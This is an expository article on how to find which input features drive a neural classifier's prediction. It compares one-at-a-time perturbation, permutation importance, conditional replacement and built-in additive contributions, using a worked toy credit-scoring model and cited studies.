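# Perturbing Inputs or Building Interpretable Networks: Two Ways to Find Which Features Drive a Neural Classifier

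## What does it mean for an input feature to drive a prediction?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. In a spreadsheet or other tabular data, each input feature is a column with its own meaning, such as income or age. The network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A trained network may have thousands or millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about why an applicant got a bad score by reading them.

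The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. With two classes, a single logit F is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), so adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

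People who receive such scores often want to know which features were responsible. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not meet that standard. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have changed the result.

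That suggestion resembles one of the two main ways to find out which features matter, which is to change a feature and watch the output without altering the trained network. The other is to design the network so that it computes each feature's share of the score as part of making the prediction. Both methods need a definition of "share", and that definition isn't obvious.

### Contributions, baselines and interactions

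A feature's contribution is its signed share of a prediction, measured relative to a baseline, which is the value or set of values that replaces the feature when an analyst treats it as absent. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes a baseline as conveying an "absence of signal". In a sentence, replacing a word with a blank does this fairly well. A column such as income has no natural blank, and the choice of baseline can change the sign of the contribution. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income lowers the logit for default by 0.04, and an applicant earns €30,000. Against a baseline of zero income, the contribution is −1.2, so income counts in the applicant's favour. Against an average income of €40,000, it is +0.4, so the same income counts against the applicant. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the applicant with someone who has no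 income, and the second with someone who earns the average.

Contributions are easiest to define in an additive model, whose score is a constant plus one function of each feature. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, define the classification version, which applies the sigmoid to this score. Each function, called a shape function, maps a feature's value to its contribution. If a feature with shape function f moves from a to b, the logit changes by f(b) − f(a), whatever the other features are, because all the other terms cancel. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that a plot of the shape function shows the feature's whole effect.

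Most neural networks are not additive, because they contain interactions. An interaction is the part of a joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. Debt may matter a great deal at a low income and hardly at all at a high one, in which case no single curve for debt is correct. For two features, the test is a second difference:

interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

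"Both" means that both features take their actual values, and "neither" means that both take their baseline values. Everything else stays fixed. The formula compares the first feature's effect when the second is present with its effect when the second is absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu interpret this geometrically, with the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. The second difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points.

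Even a single unit of a neural network can fail this test. The most common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. If one such unit adds two features that can each be −1 or 1, its four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The second difference is 2, so the features interact even though the formula contains no multiplication.

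Statisticians faced this problem long before neural networks. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to nineteenth-century crop experiments at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial designs, which try every combination of the factors. Many researchers still preferred to study one question at a time. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher insisted that factorial designs were the only way to learn about interactions. Almost the same argument applies to perturbing a neural network's inputs one at a time.

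### An example model

A small classifier makes these definitions concrete. It has five yes/no features, x1 to x5, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its logit is

F = −3 + x1 + 3(x2 AND x3) + 4(x4 OR x5)

The AND term equals 1 only when both of its features are 1. The OR term equals 1 when at least one of its features is 1. When all five features are 1, F is 5 and the probability is 0.993. At the baseline, where all five are 0, F is −3 and the probability is 0.047. An explanation of the all-ones case therefore has to account for an 8-point increase in the logit.

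The first feature adds 1 point regardless of the others. The features x2 and x3 work only together, which is called synergy. With the other features at 0, the logit is 0 when both are on and −3 otherwise, so the second difference is 0 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. The features x4 and x5 can stand in for each other, which is called redundancy. The logit is 1 when either or both are on and −3 when neither is, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −4. A positive interaction here means that two features together raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they raise it by less. Another form of interaction is gating, where one feature switches another's effect on or off. The AND term also fits that description, since x3 has an effect only when x2 is 1.

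The formula shows that 1 point comes from x1, 3 from the AND term and 4 from the OR term, but it doesn't determine how much of the 3 belongs to x2 or how much of the 4 belongs to x5. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that many seemingly unrelated explanation methods differ only in how they fill in absent features and how much of the interactions they include in the scores for individual features. Two methods can therefore report different contributions for x2 without either making an arithmetic error.

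### Logit or probability

The example model also shows why an explanation has to specify which output it explains. The formula has no interaction between x1 and x4. With the remaining features at 0, the four combinations of x1 and x4 give the following outputs.

| x1 | x4 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

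In the logit column, the second difference is 2 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 0. In the probability column, it is about 0.08. If x2 and x3 are 1 instead of 0, the second difference is still 0 for the logit but about −0.22 for the probability. The probability scale therefore shows an interaction that is absent from the formula, and the sign of that interaction depends on features outside the pair. This happens because the sigmoid is steep near a probability of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. *Non-significant p-values?*, a paper on logistic regression, describes the same effect in statistical models with no interaction terms.

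The same change in logit can lead to different outcomes for different people. Dervovic and colleagues imagine two applicants, Alice with a predicted risk of 0.10 and Bob with 0.25, under a rule that labels anyone at 0.5 or above high-risk. One feature goes up by one unit for both, which adds 1.61 to each logit and so multiplies each person's odds by 5. Alice's risk rises to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, so only Bob is labeled high-risk.

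The choice of scale also affects rankings. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares explanations of the same model in log-odds and in probability and finds that the important features come out in a different order. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining the logit wherever possible because probabilities are inherently non-additive. This is sound advice for studying what a network computes, since additive models add up in logits, and using them avoids mistaking the sigmoid's curvature for an interaction between features. But almost nobody thinks in logits, and a lender or an applicant wants to know about the risk. How much a given change in the logit changes that risk depends on the person's starting probability.

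### One prediction or a whole dataset

An explanation of which features matter can be local or global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define its usual form as a list with one number per feature. A global explanation describes the model across many inputs. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, connect both to sensitivity analysis, the long-established study of how a system's inputs influence its output, and point out that global sensitivity has no single definition. Fumagalli and colleagues measure it in two ways, by how much of the variation in the model's output a set of features accounts for and by how much the features reduce the model's errors.

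Local and global answers can conflict even when both are exact. Suppose that half the people in a dataset have x1 = 1, and 99% have at least one of x4 and x5. For nearly everyone, the OR term adds 4 points relative to the all-zeros baseline, while x1 adds at most 1. But because the OR term hardly varies from person to person, its variance is only about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for x1, so a ranking by variance puts x1 first. A bank that used this ranking to explain one customer's score would give that customer the wrong reason.

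### Explanations from outside and from inside

If a network with thousands of weights computes F exactly but nobody has the formula, an analyst can query the network with chosen inputs and work out the features' contributions from the outputs. The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure computes it after training and the prediction does not depend on it. The simplest post-hoc method is one-at-a-time perturbation, which replaces a single feature, holds the others fixed and records the change in output.

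The alternative is a built-in contribution, a per-feature quantity that the network itself computes and uses to predict. For example, a network might process each feature in its own branch and add the branches' outputs to get the logit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes post-hoc methods, which apply a separate explainer to a finished model, from self-interpretable networks, which deliver the explanation together with the prediction. It also warns that having a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that they are meaningful, because without further constraints they may reflect spurious correlations or depend on interactions with other features.

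Some researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others distinguish sharply between them. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collect published definitions of both words in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. Whether a number is used to compute the prediction is a clearer test than either word.

### Two ways for an explanation to be correct

An explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the world, or the reverse. Fidelity is accuracy about the model, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish from truth about the process that actually produces the outcomes. Suppose x1 has no influence on whether people default, and the example model adds 1 to the logit for x1 only because x1 happened to go along with default in the training data. The statement "x1 adds 1 to the logit" then has perfect fidelity, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a fact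 about borrowers.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that one method can describe either the model or the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. They deliberately left out body mass index. They computed Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added to the baseline. When they filled in absent features without regard to the known ones, body mass index received no credit, as it should in a description of the model. When they filled in values that typically accompany the known ones, it received credit because it is correlated with features that the model uses.

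Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two tasks. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants reset their features to the average, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. In the second, the researchers took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that respects correlations recovered more of the 40. An applicant who wants a better score therefore needs the version that ignores correlations, while the other is more useful to a biologist looking for causes. Lowering the predicted risk need not lower the applicant's actual chance of default, though.

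Perturbation and built-in contributions both aim first to describe the model faithfully, whether or not the model is good. Perturbation works on any network that an analyst can query, but it takes extra computation and may miss the joint effects of features. A built-in design supplies its contributions with every prediction, but the restrictions that make them readable may reduce accuracy if the data contain interactions that the design cannot express. For a network like the example model, the comparison depends on which of the 8 points each approach can trace to the right features, how much accuracy and computing time it gives up, and whether the people who receive the result can read it correctly.

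## What does perturbing one feature at a time measure?

One-at-a-time perturbation measures how far a network's output moves when one feature takes a different value and all the others stay as they were. For a single prediction, the steps are:

1. Submit the actual input x and record its logit, F(x).
2. Replace feature i with its baseline value, b_i, and leave the other features alone.
3. Submit the altered input and record the new logit.
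4. Subtract the new logit from F(x). The difference is the feature's score.
5. Restore the original value and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next feature.

Perturbing one feature at a time takes p + 1 predictions for p features with one baseline value each. Some analysts draw several random replacements for each feature and average the results. With 20 features and 100 draws per feature, this takes 2,001 predictions instead of 21.

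In the example model, the all-ones input has a logit of 5. Setting each feature to 0 in turn gives these results:

| Feature set to 0 | New logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 3 |
| x3 | 2 | 3 |
| x4 | 5 | 0 |
| x5 | 5 | 0 |

The scores sum to 7, while the logit at all ones is 8 points above the baseline, and the two numbers are close only by coincidence. The 3 points of the AND term are counted twice, once under x2 and once under x3. The 4 points of the OR term aren't counted at all, because either x4 or x5 alone is enough to keep that term on. Each score is still correct, since changing x4 alone, for example, leaves the logit at 5, but the five scores can't be read as shares of one total.

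### Exactness in additive models

If the network computes an additive model, the scores really are shares of the total. Replacing x_i with b_i alters only the term for feature i, whose shape function is f_i, and all the other terms cancel, so

score of feature i = f_i(x_i) − f_i(b_i)

This is the feature's contribution relative to the baseline. The features' scores add up to F(x) − F(b), the full difference in output between the input and the baseline. If the analyst averages over random replacements, the second term becomes the average of f_i over the draws. For a linear model with coefficient β_i and average replacement μ_i, the score is β_i(x_i − μ_i). Chen and colleagues give the same formula for the Shapley value that ignores correlations, so for a linear model, averaging over feature orders gives the same scores as perturbing one feature at a time.

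Only the feature under test has to be additive. In the example model, x1 gets exactly 1 point even though the other four features interact. This holds only for the logit, because the sigmoid makes the effect of x1 on the probability depend on the other features.

### Variants of the procedure

By the 1990s, researchers were perturbing the inputs of neural networks, often to find inputs to delete. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) lists several methods from that decade. Scardi and Harding added random noise to one input at a time and recorded the change in the network's error. Lek and colleagues varied one input across its range, held the others fixed, and plotted the output. Garson's method multiplied the weights along each path from an input to the output. This is fast and needs no predictions, but it ignores the values that the inputs take.

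These methods described a network as a whole. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko used perturbation to explain individual predictions from any classifier that outputs probabilities. To treat a feature as unknown, they averaged the prediction over its possible values, weighted by how common each value was. The feature's contribution was the difference between the original prediction and this average. Vincent Lemaire and colleagues published a similar method in the same year.

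A partial derivative is the change in output divided by the change in one feature, as the change in that feature shrinks to zero. For a neural network, the chain rule gives this derivative layer by layer from the weights and the slopes of the units' nonlinear functions, so the analyst doesn't have to perturb anything. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz summarize the derivatives over a dataset by their mean and standard deviation. A nonzero mean with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, and values near zero for both indicate no effect. The features first need a common scale, because otherwise a derivative per euro looks tiny beside a derivative per year of age.

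Averages can hide a feature that matters only in one region. Suppose one feature has a derivative of 10 for one customer in a hundred and 0 for the rest, and another has a derivative of 0.5 for everyone. The second feature has the larger average (0.5 against 0.1), but the first has the larger root mean square (1 against 0.5) and the larger maximum (10 against 0.5). In *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) plot the whole range of such summaries, from the average to the maximum, as a curve for each feature. A steep climb in the curve suggests that the feature's effect is concentrated in part of the data.

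Derivatives can also miss large effects. If a network's score drops sharply at an income of €20,000 and is flat elsewhere, the derivative is zero for someone earning €30,000, even though replacing that income with €15,000 would greatly change the prediction. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises this problem for thresholds that lie away from the observed data. For yes/no features, a derivative describes a move toward a value that no real person has.

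Changing one pixel of an image seldom affects the class score much, so occlusion treats a patch of pixels as the feature. The analyst covers the patch, usually with grey as the baseline, and records how far the class score falls. Sliding the patch across the image gives a map of the scores.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, extends the procedure to a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column's values across the rows and records how much the model's average error rises. This requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions, and it measures lost accuracy rather than a signed change in the logit. For squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, the importance is the average squared change in output. If x1 adds 1 point and half the people have it, shuffling changes the output by 1 point for half the rows, so the importance is 0.5, or twice the variance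 of the column. More generally, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that when the features are independent, the importance is twice the variance in the output that would remain if every feature except the shuffled one were fixed.

The Morris method, published in 1991 for computer simulations, starts from a random input and changes each feature in turn without restoring the earlier ones. This produces a path of p + 1 inputs, and the process is repeated from several other starting points. The difference in output at each step is called an elementary effect. In the example model, if every combination of features is equally likely, the elementary effect of x1 is always 1. For x2 it is 3 when x3 is on and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. For x4 it is 4 when x5 is off and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. If a feature's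 elementary effects vary, the feature interacts with another or has a curved effect, but the variation alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Scholbeck and colleagues report that the method is still used for screening because it needs little computation, and that critics fault one-at-a-time designs for leaving important areas unexplored. Around a single input, the basic procedure tests 6 of the 32 possible inputs in the example model. With 20 yes/no features, it would test 21 of more than a million.

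The most compute-intensive variant, LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), deletes the feature, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors. It measures how much useful information the feature holds that the other features lack. If a table contains income twice, once in euros and once in dollars, deleting either column does not reduce accuracy, even if the original network relied heavily on one of them. LOCO therefore describes the data and the training procedure more than the finished network.

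Retraining also introduces chance. Networks that predict about equally well can give features different importance because they started from different random weights or saw different samples. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show that averaging the networks' predictions and then scoring the combined model is generally more accurate than scoring each network and averaging the scores. This holds when the networks' own errors are the main source of inaccuracy, as the researchers expect for complex models. Averaging scores reduces random variation but leaves each network's errors in place, whereas the combined model makes smaller errors. Scoring the combined model helps a biologist who wants to know which proteins predict a disease, but not a loan applicant who needs an explanation of the one network that the bank used.

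### Choosing the replacement

The analyst has to choose a replacement for the feature's value, and the four common choices can give very different scores. Consider x2 at the all-ones input of the example model. Suppose 80% of people have x2 = 1, including everyone with x3 = 1.

| Replacement for x2 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 |
| The mean, 0.8 | Depends on the network |
| Random draws from the whole column | 0.6 |
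| Random draws from people who match on the other features | 0 |

Setting x2 to 0 turns off the AND term, so the loss is the full 3 points. When x2 is drawn at random from its column, it stays at 1 four times out of five and becomes 0 otherwise, so the average loss is 0.6. The matching people all have x3 = 1 and therefore x2 = 1, so drawing x2 from them causes no loss.

The mean is awkward because no one has an x2 of 0.8 and the formula doesn't define AND for such a value, though a real network will still return a number. One network might compute the AND term as ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) and another as ReLU(2·x2 + 2·x3 − 3). Both are correct for every combination of 0 and 1. But when x2 is 0.8 and x3 is 1, the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second 0.6, so the scores for x2 are 0.6 and 1.2. In general, a model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on inputs like those it was trained on.

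*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) uses the mean only for continuous features. For a categorical feature, it substitutes the most common value other than the actual one, which flips a yes/no feature. Even for a continuous feature, the mean may not represent a typical outcome. If young and old borrowers are risky and middle-aged ones are safe, replacing age with its mean compares every applicant with the safest group. Drawing ages at random instead compares each applicant with borrowers of all ages.

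### Inputs the network never saw

When features are correlated, replacing one with a random draw can create impossible people, because the draw doesn't depend on the person's other features. Borgonovo and colleagues mention datasets in which shuffling produces retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch point out that, in a model with both sex and pregnancy as features, shuffling tests pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The network has no training data for such people, so it extrapolates.

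Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with ten features. The outcome was a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for each of the first five features and 1.2 for the ninth. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, it still ranked the features correctly for the linear models, but for the neural networks and random forests it ranked those two above the other three features of equal weight, and frequently above the ninth. Correlation therefore distorted the scores only when the model was flexible enough to go wrong where it had no data.

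A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended on only the first of two features, but their correlation was 0.9, so nearly all the cases lay near a diagonal line. Shuffling scattered the test points across the whole square. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks and found that the networks' predictions differed much more away from the diagonal than near it. Because of such fluctuations, shuffling the second feature changes the output and makes that irrelevant feature look important.

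Conditional replacement avoids most impossible inputs by drawing a value that fits the person's other features. This requires a model of how the features depend on each other, which explains the subtitle of the journal version by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*: variable importance requires at least one more model. Borgonovo and colleagues describe one way to do it:

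1. Convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale according to its rank in the data.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the feature's observed range. If the features depend on each other in the same way as variables in a multivariate normal distribution, the new rows also have the same joint distribution as the real ones. Another strategy in the same paper moves each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it, so the altered row stays close to a real one.

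These remedies also change what the score measures. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to the variance that remains once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves 19% of the variance of the other. Each feature's conditional importance is then 19% of its unconditional importance, although the model's coefficients are the same. A low score may mean that the model hardly uses the feature, or that other features nearly determine it.

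The same distinction matters with real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the finished model, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new one. Presumably the new model could get much of the same information from the other weather and calendar features. The second ranking is more useful to a city that wants to drop a sensor, and the first is more useful to an engineer studying the model already in use.

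### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to use unconditional or conditional draws. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that unconditional draws are correct for explaining a model. In their example, a model copies its first feature and ignores its second. The two features are always equal in the population, and each has a 50% chance of being 1.

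For a person whose features are both 1, replacing the first feature with unconditional draws lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5, and replacing the second changes nothing. This is correct, because the model uses only the first feature. With conditional draws, replacing either feature changes nothing, because the other one determines its value, so the first feature gets a score of 0 even though the model uses it. Conditioning can also credit the unused feature. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that the second feature is 1 raises it to 1, because the first must then be 1 too. Learning the second feature after the first adds nothing, so its Shapley value, which averages over the two orders, is 0.25.

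Janzing and colleagues base their position on the causal relation between a program's inputs and its output, which holds whatever the causal relations in the outside world. An analyst can enter any income with any level of debt, and setting one input by hand gives no new information about the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend restricted shuffling, but they cite a result that supports this view: the average squared change under unrestricted shuffling is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. The copying model shows that this isn't always true for conditional draws.

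The best counterargument is that the network's behavior on impossible inputs is irrelevant in practice. No retired child will ever apply for a loan, so the network's output for one cannot have affected any decision. Scholbeck and colleagues accept that predictions on such inputs are accurate information about the model, but question the value of an explanation where the model reflects nothing real. Part of the disagreement arises because Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the weights that generated the data, while Janzing and colleagues compare them with the function the model computes. If a network fluctuates wildly on impossible inputs, its high permutation score accurately describes the network but is misleading about the data.

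Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene experiments favored different versions, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They add that conditional scores can help to detect hidden discrimination, because a sensitive feature that the developers left out still gets credit if the model relies on close substitutes for it. They also point out that an analyst who wants to learn about the data can sometimes change the model instead of the explanation. In the gene experiment, the original training method tended to select only one gene from a correlated group. A different method spread the weight across the group, so unconditional scores could then reflect the correlations too.

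A third position accounts for causes among the features themselves. If losing income leads people to borrow, then changing someone's income in the real world would also change their debt. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces ordinary conditioning with the effects of intervening on a feature in this way. When two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the results match the unconditional ones, since changing one feature would not change the other. When one feature causes the other, the results can differ. This comes closer to what an applicant wants to know before acting, but it requires knowledge of cause and effect that the network doesn't contain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter a source of controversy.

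Unconditional replacement has the stronger case for finding out what drove a network's output, because conditional replacement can assign zero importance to the only feature that affects the output. But the analyst should check whether the altered inputs resemble real ones. As a safeguard for small perturbations, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing them only where the training data are dense.

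### Testing whether a score could be due to chance

A feature's average score over a sample can differ from zero by luck. The test in *AICO* computes a p-value for the feature, using a finished model and data that the model has not seen. For each row, the analyst replaces the feature with its reference value and records whether the prediction error rises or falls. If masking the feature does no systematic harm, the error should rise in at most about half the rows, like heads in fair coin tosses. With 100 rows, the test finds the feature significant at the 5% level if the error rises in 59 or more. If it rises in exactly 58, the test randomly declares the feature significant with a probability of about one in four. This makes the false alarm rate exactly 5% when the true chance of a rise is one half. The test makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the type of model.

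Giesecke and colleagues tried the test on a neural network trained on simulated data, with 12 features that affected the outcome and 7 that did not. In all ten repetitions, the test identified the 12 relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. Retraining without each feature and two tests based on conditional draws also found all 12, but sometimes flagged irrelevant features. The new test was more than a thousand times faster than the fastest of these three methods and about four times faster than permutation importance. It gave wrong results when an irrelevant feature was almost perfectly correlated with a relevant one, because the network did not separate their effects.

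When the researchers instead started with every feature at its reference value and restored one at a time, they were less likely to detect three features that affected the outcome mainly through interactions. In the example model, starting from an all-zeros input and restoring one feature at a time gives scores of 1, 0, 0, 4 and 4, while the usual direction gives 1, 3, 3, 0 and 0.

Giesecke and colleagues then applied the test to data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, using a set of decision-tree models that predict default. An ensemble of neural networks gave nearly identical results. Repayment status in each of the previous six months was significant. Marital status, sex and age were also significant, but their effects were at least ten times smaller. The amounts billed and paid were not significant.

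A non-significant result doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. If a feature greatly improves the predictions for 30% of customers and slightly worsens them for the rest, masking it raises the error in only 30% of rows, and the test will not find it significant. Counting rows can also make a yes/no feature that doesn't help prediction look significant, if masking flips its value. Suppose that x1 has no connection with default but the network adds 1 to the default logit when x1 = 1, that 70% of people have x1 = 0, and that 80% of people repay. Flipping x1 raises the error for people with x1 = 0 who repay (56% of the total) and people with x1 = 1 who default (6%). The error therefore rises in 62% of rows, and in a large sample x1 is highly significant. Sex has two values in the Taiwanese data, so its small p-value is good evidence that the model uses it, but weaker evidence that it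 helps to predict who will default.

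## Which interactions does one-at-a-time perturbation miss?

Interactions between features can distort one-at-a-time scores even when the analyst measures every score exactly. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) state the usual criticism strongly in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, writing that methods that change one input at a time "fail to account for any joint effects between the variables". Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) are more cautious in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, writing that replacing single features works as long as the model is additive but can otherwise give misleading explanations.

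In the example model, the strong form is true of the OR term, because x4 and x5 both score 0, but not of the AND term, because the scores of x2 and x3 come entirely from their joint effect.

### How joint effects enter the scores

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) separate joint effects from individual ones by writing the difference between a prediction and the baseline as a sum of terms, one for each feature and one for each group of features. A single feature's term is the change in output when only that feature takes its actual value. A pair's term is whatever the two features add beyond their single terms, which is the second difference again. The term for a group of three is what remains after subtracting its single and pair terms, and larger groups follow the same pattern.

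For the all-ones input and the all-zeros baseline, only five terms of the example model differ from zero:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 with x3 | 3 |
| x4 | 4 |
| x5 | 4 |
| x4 with x5 | −4 |

They sum to 8, as they should. Removing a feature deletes every term involving it, so its one-at-a-time score is the sum of those terms. Removing either x2 or x3 deletes the 3 points they share. Removing x4 deletes both 4 and −4, so its score is 0. The five scores therefore count each pair's term twice and sum to 8 + 3 − 4 = 7.

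Restoring one feature at a time to the baseline picks up only the single terms, so it gives 1, 0, 0, 4 and 4. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes removing features and restoring them as the reverse of each other and concludes that both neglect complex interactions. That is true of restoring features to the baseline. Removing them from the actual input does include the interactions, but it mixes them into the scores of individual features, and they can't be separated again.

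### Redundancy

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain the OR problem with the example of asking someone who knows logic for the value of 1 OR 1. The person answers 1, and would still answer 1 if just one of the values were hidden, so each value seems irrelevant when tested alone. But if both were hidden, the person could no longer be sure of the answer. Each test is correct on its own, but it is a mistake to conclude from two zero importance scores that the pair doesn't matter. The criticism applied to the perturbation method that Kononenko had published with Robnik-Šikonja two years earlier.

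In the example model, removing both x4 and x5 lowers the logit from 5 to 1 and the probability from 0.993 to 0.731. Someone who chose which features to change based on the zero scores from removing each feature alone would leave both unchanged.

The same thing happens with continuous inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat:

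y = min(i1 + i2, 1)

One-at-a-time perturbation can miss two inputs when either alone is enough to produce the output. A single ReLU can create this interaction, as in y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) for nonnegative inputs. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 lowers their sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the output unchanged. The derivatives are also zero there, because the output is constant wherever the sum exceeds 1. Multiplying each derivative by its input, another common score, therefore gives zero too. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation.

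Perturbation sometimes detects part of an effect that derivatives miss. If both inputs are 0.7, the output is 1 and both derivatives are still zero. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output to 0.7, so each input scores 0.3. Together, the scores account for 0.6 of the output's total rise from 0 to 1.

Saturation is a practical concern in genetics, where researchers simulate changes to a DNA sequence one position at a time and check whether a network's prediction changes. If the sequence contains two copies of a pattern and the network needs only one, damaging either copy alone doesn't change the prediction.

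The sigmoid can cause saturation even in an additive model. Suppose five yes/no features each add 2 points to a logit that starts at −3. With all five on, the logit is 7 and the probability is 0.999. Removing any one feature lowers the probability by only 0.006, so the five scores sum to 0.03, but removing all five lowers it by 0.95. An analyst who perturbs a very confident classifier and records probabilities may therefore find that no feature seems to matter. In this example, recording logits instead would give each feature its correct score of 2.

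*TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting, tests a less extreme case than exact copies, using two equally noisy copies of a single signal and six features of pure noise. Removing one feature at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value. Presumably each copy still helped to average out the noise in the other, so removing either one made the forecasts worse. When the correlation between the two features was only 0.20, the one-at-a-time scores were indistinguishable from Shapley-based ones. When redundancy is complete, the scores fall to zero, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found for teams of AI agents in which every agent had a clone that could do its work.

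### Synergy

Synergy causes overcounting instead, because the same points count once for every feature involved. The overcount grows with the number of features in the group. If a 3-point term needed ten features at once, each would score 3, for a total of 30.

Kozlova and Yeomans use a simpler example, revenue as quantity times price, which shows why their criticism is right in their own field. Suppose a company sells 100 units at €10, and the baseline is 80 units at €8. Revenue is €1,000 instead of €640, a difference of €360. If an analyst starts from the actual values, returning the quantity to 80 lowers revenue by €200, and so does returning the price to €8. These scores sum to €400 because each includes the €40 that comes from selling 20 extra units at an extra €2. But sensitivity analysts usually start from the baseline. Raising either the quantity or the price alone then adds €160,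 and neither score includes the €40.

Perturbation can be more informative than derivatives when the output requires features together. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the output is 2, and setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so both inputs score 2. The smaller input has a derivative of 1, but the larger one has a derivative of 0 and looks irrelevant because a tiny change in it has no effect.

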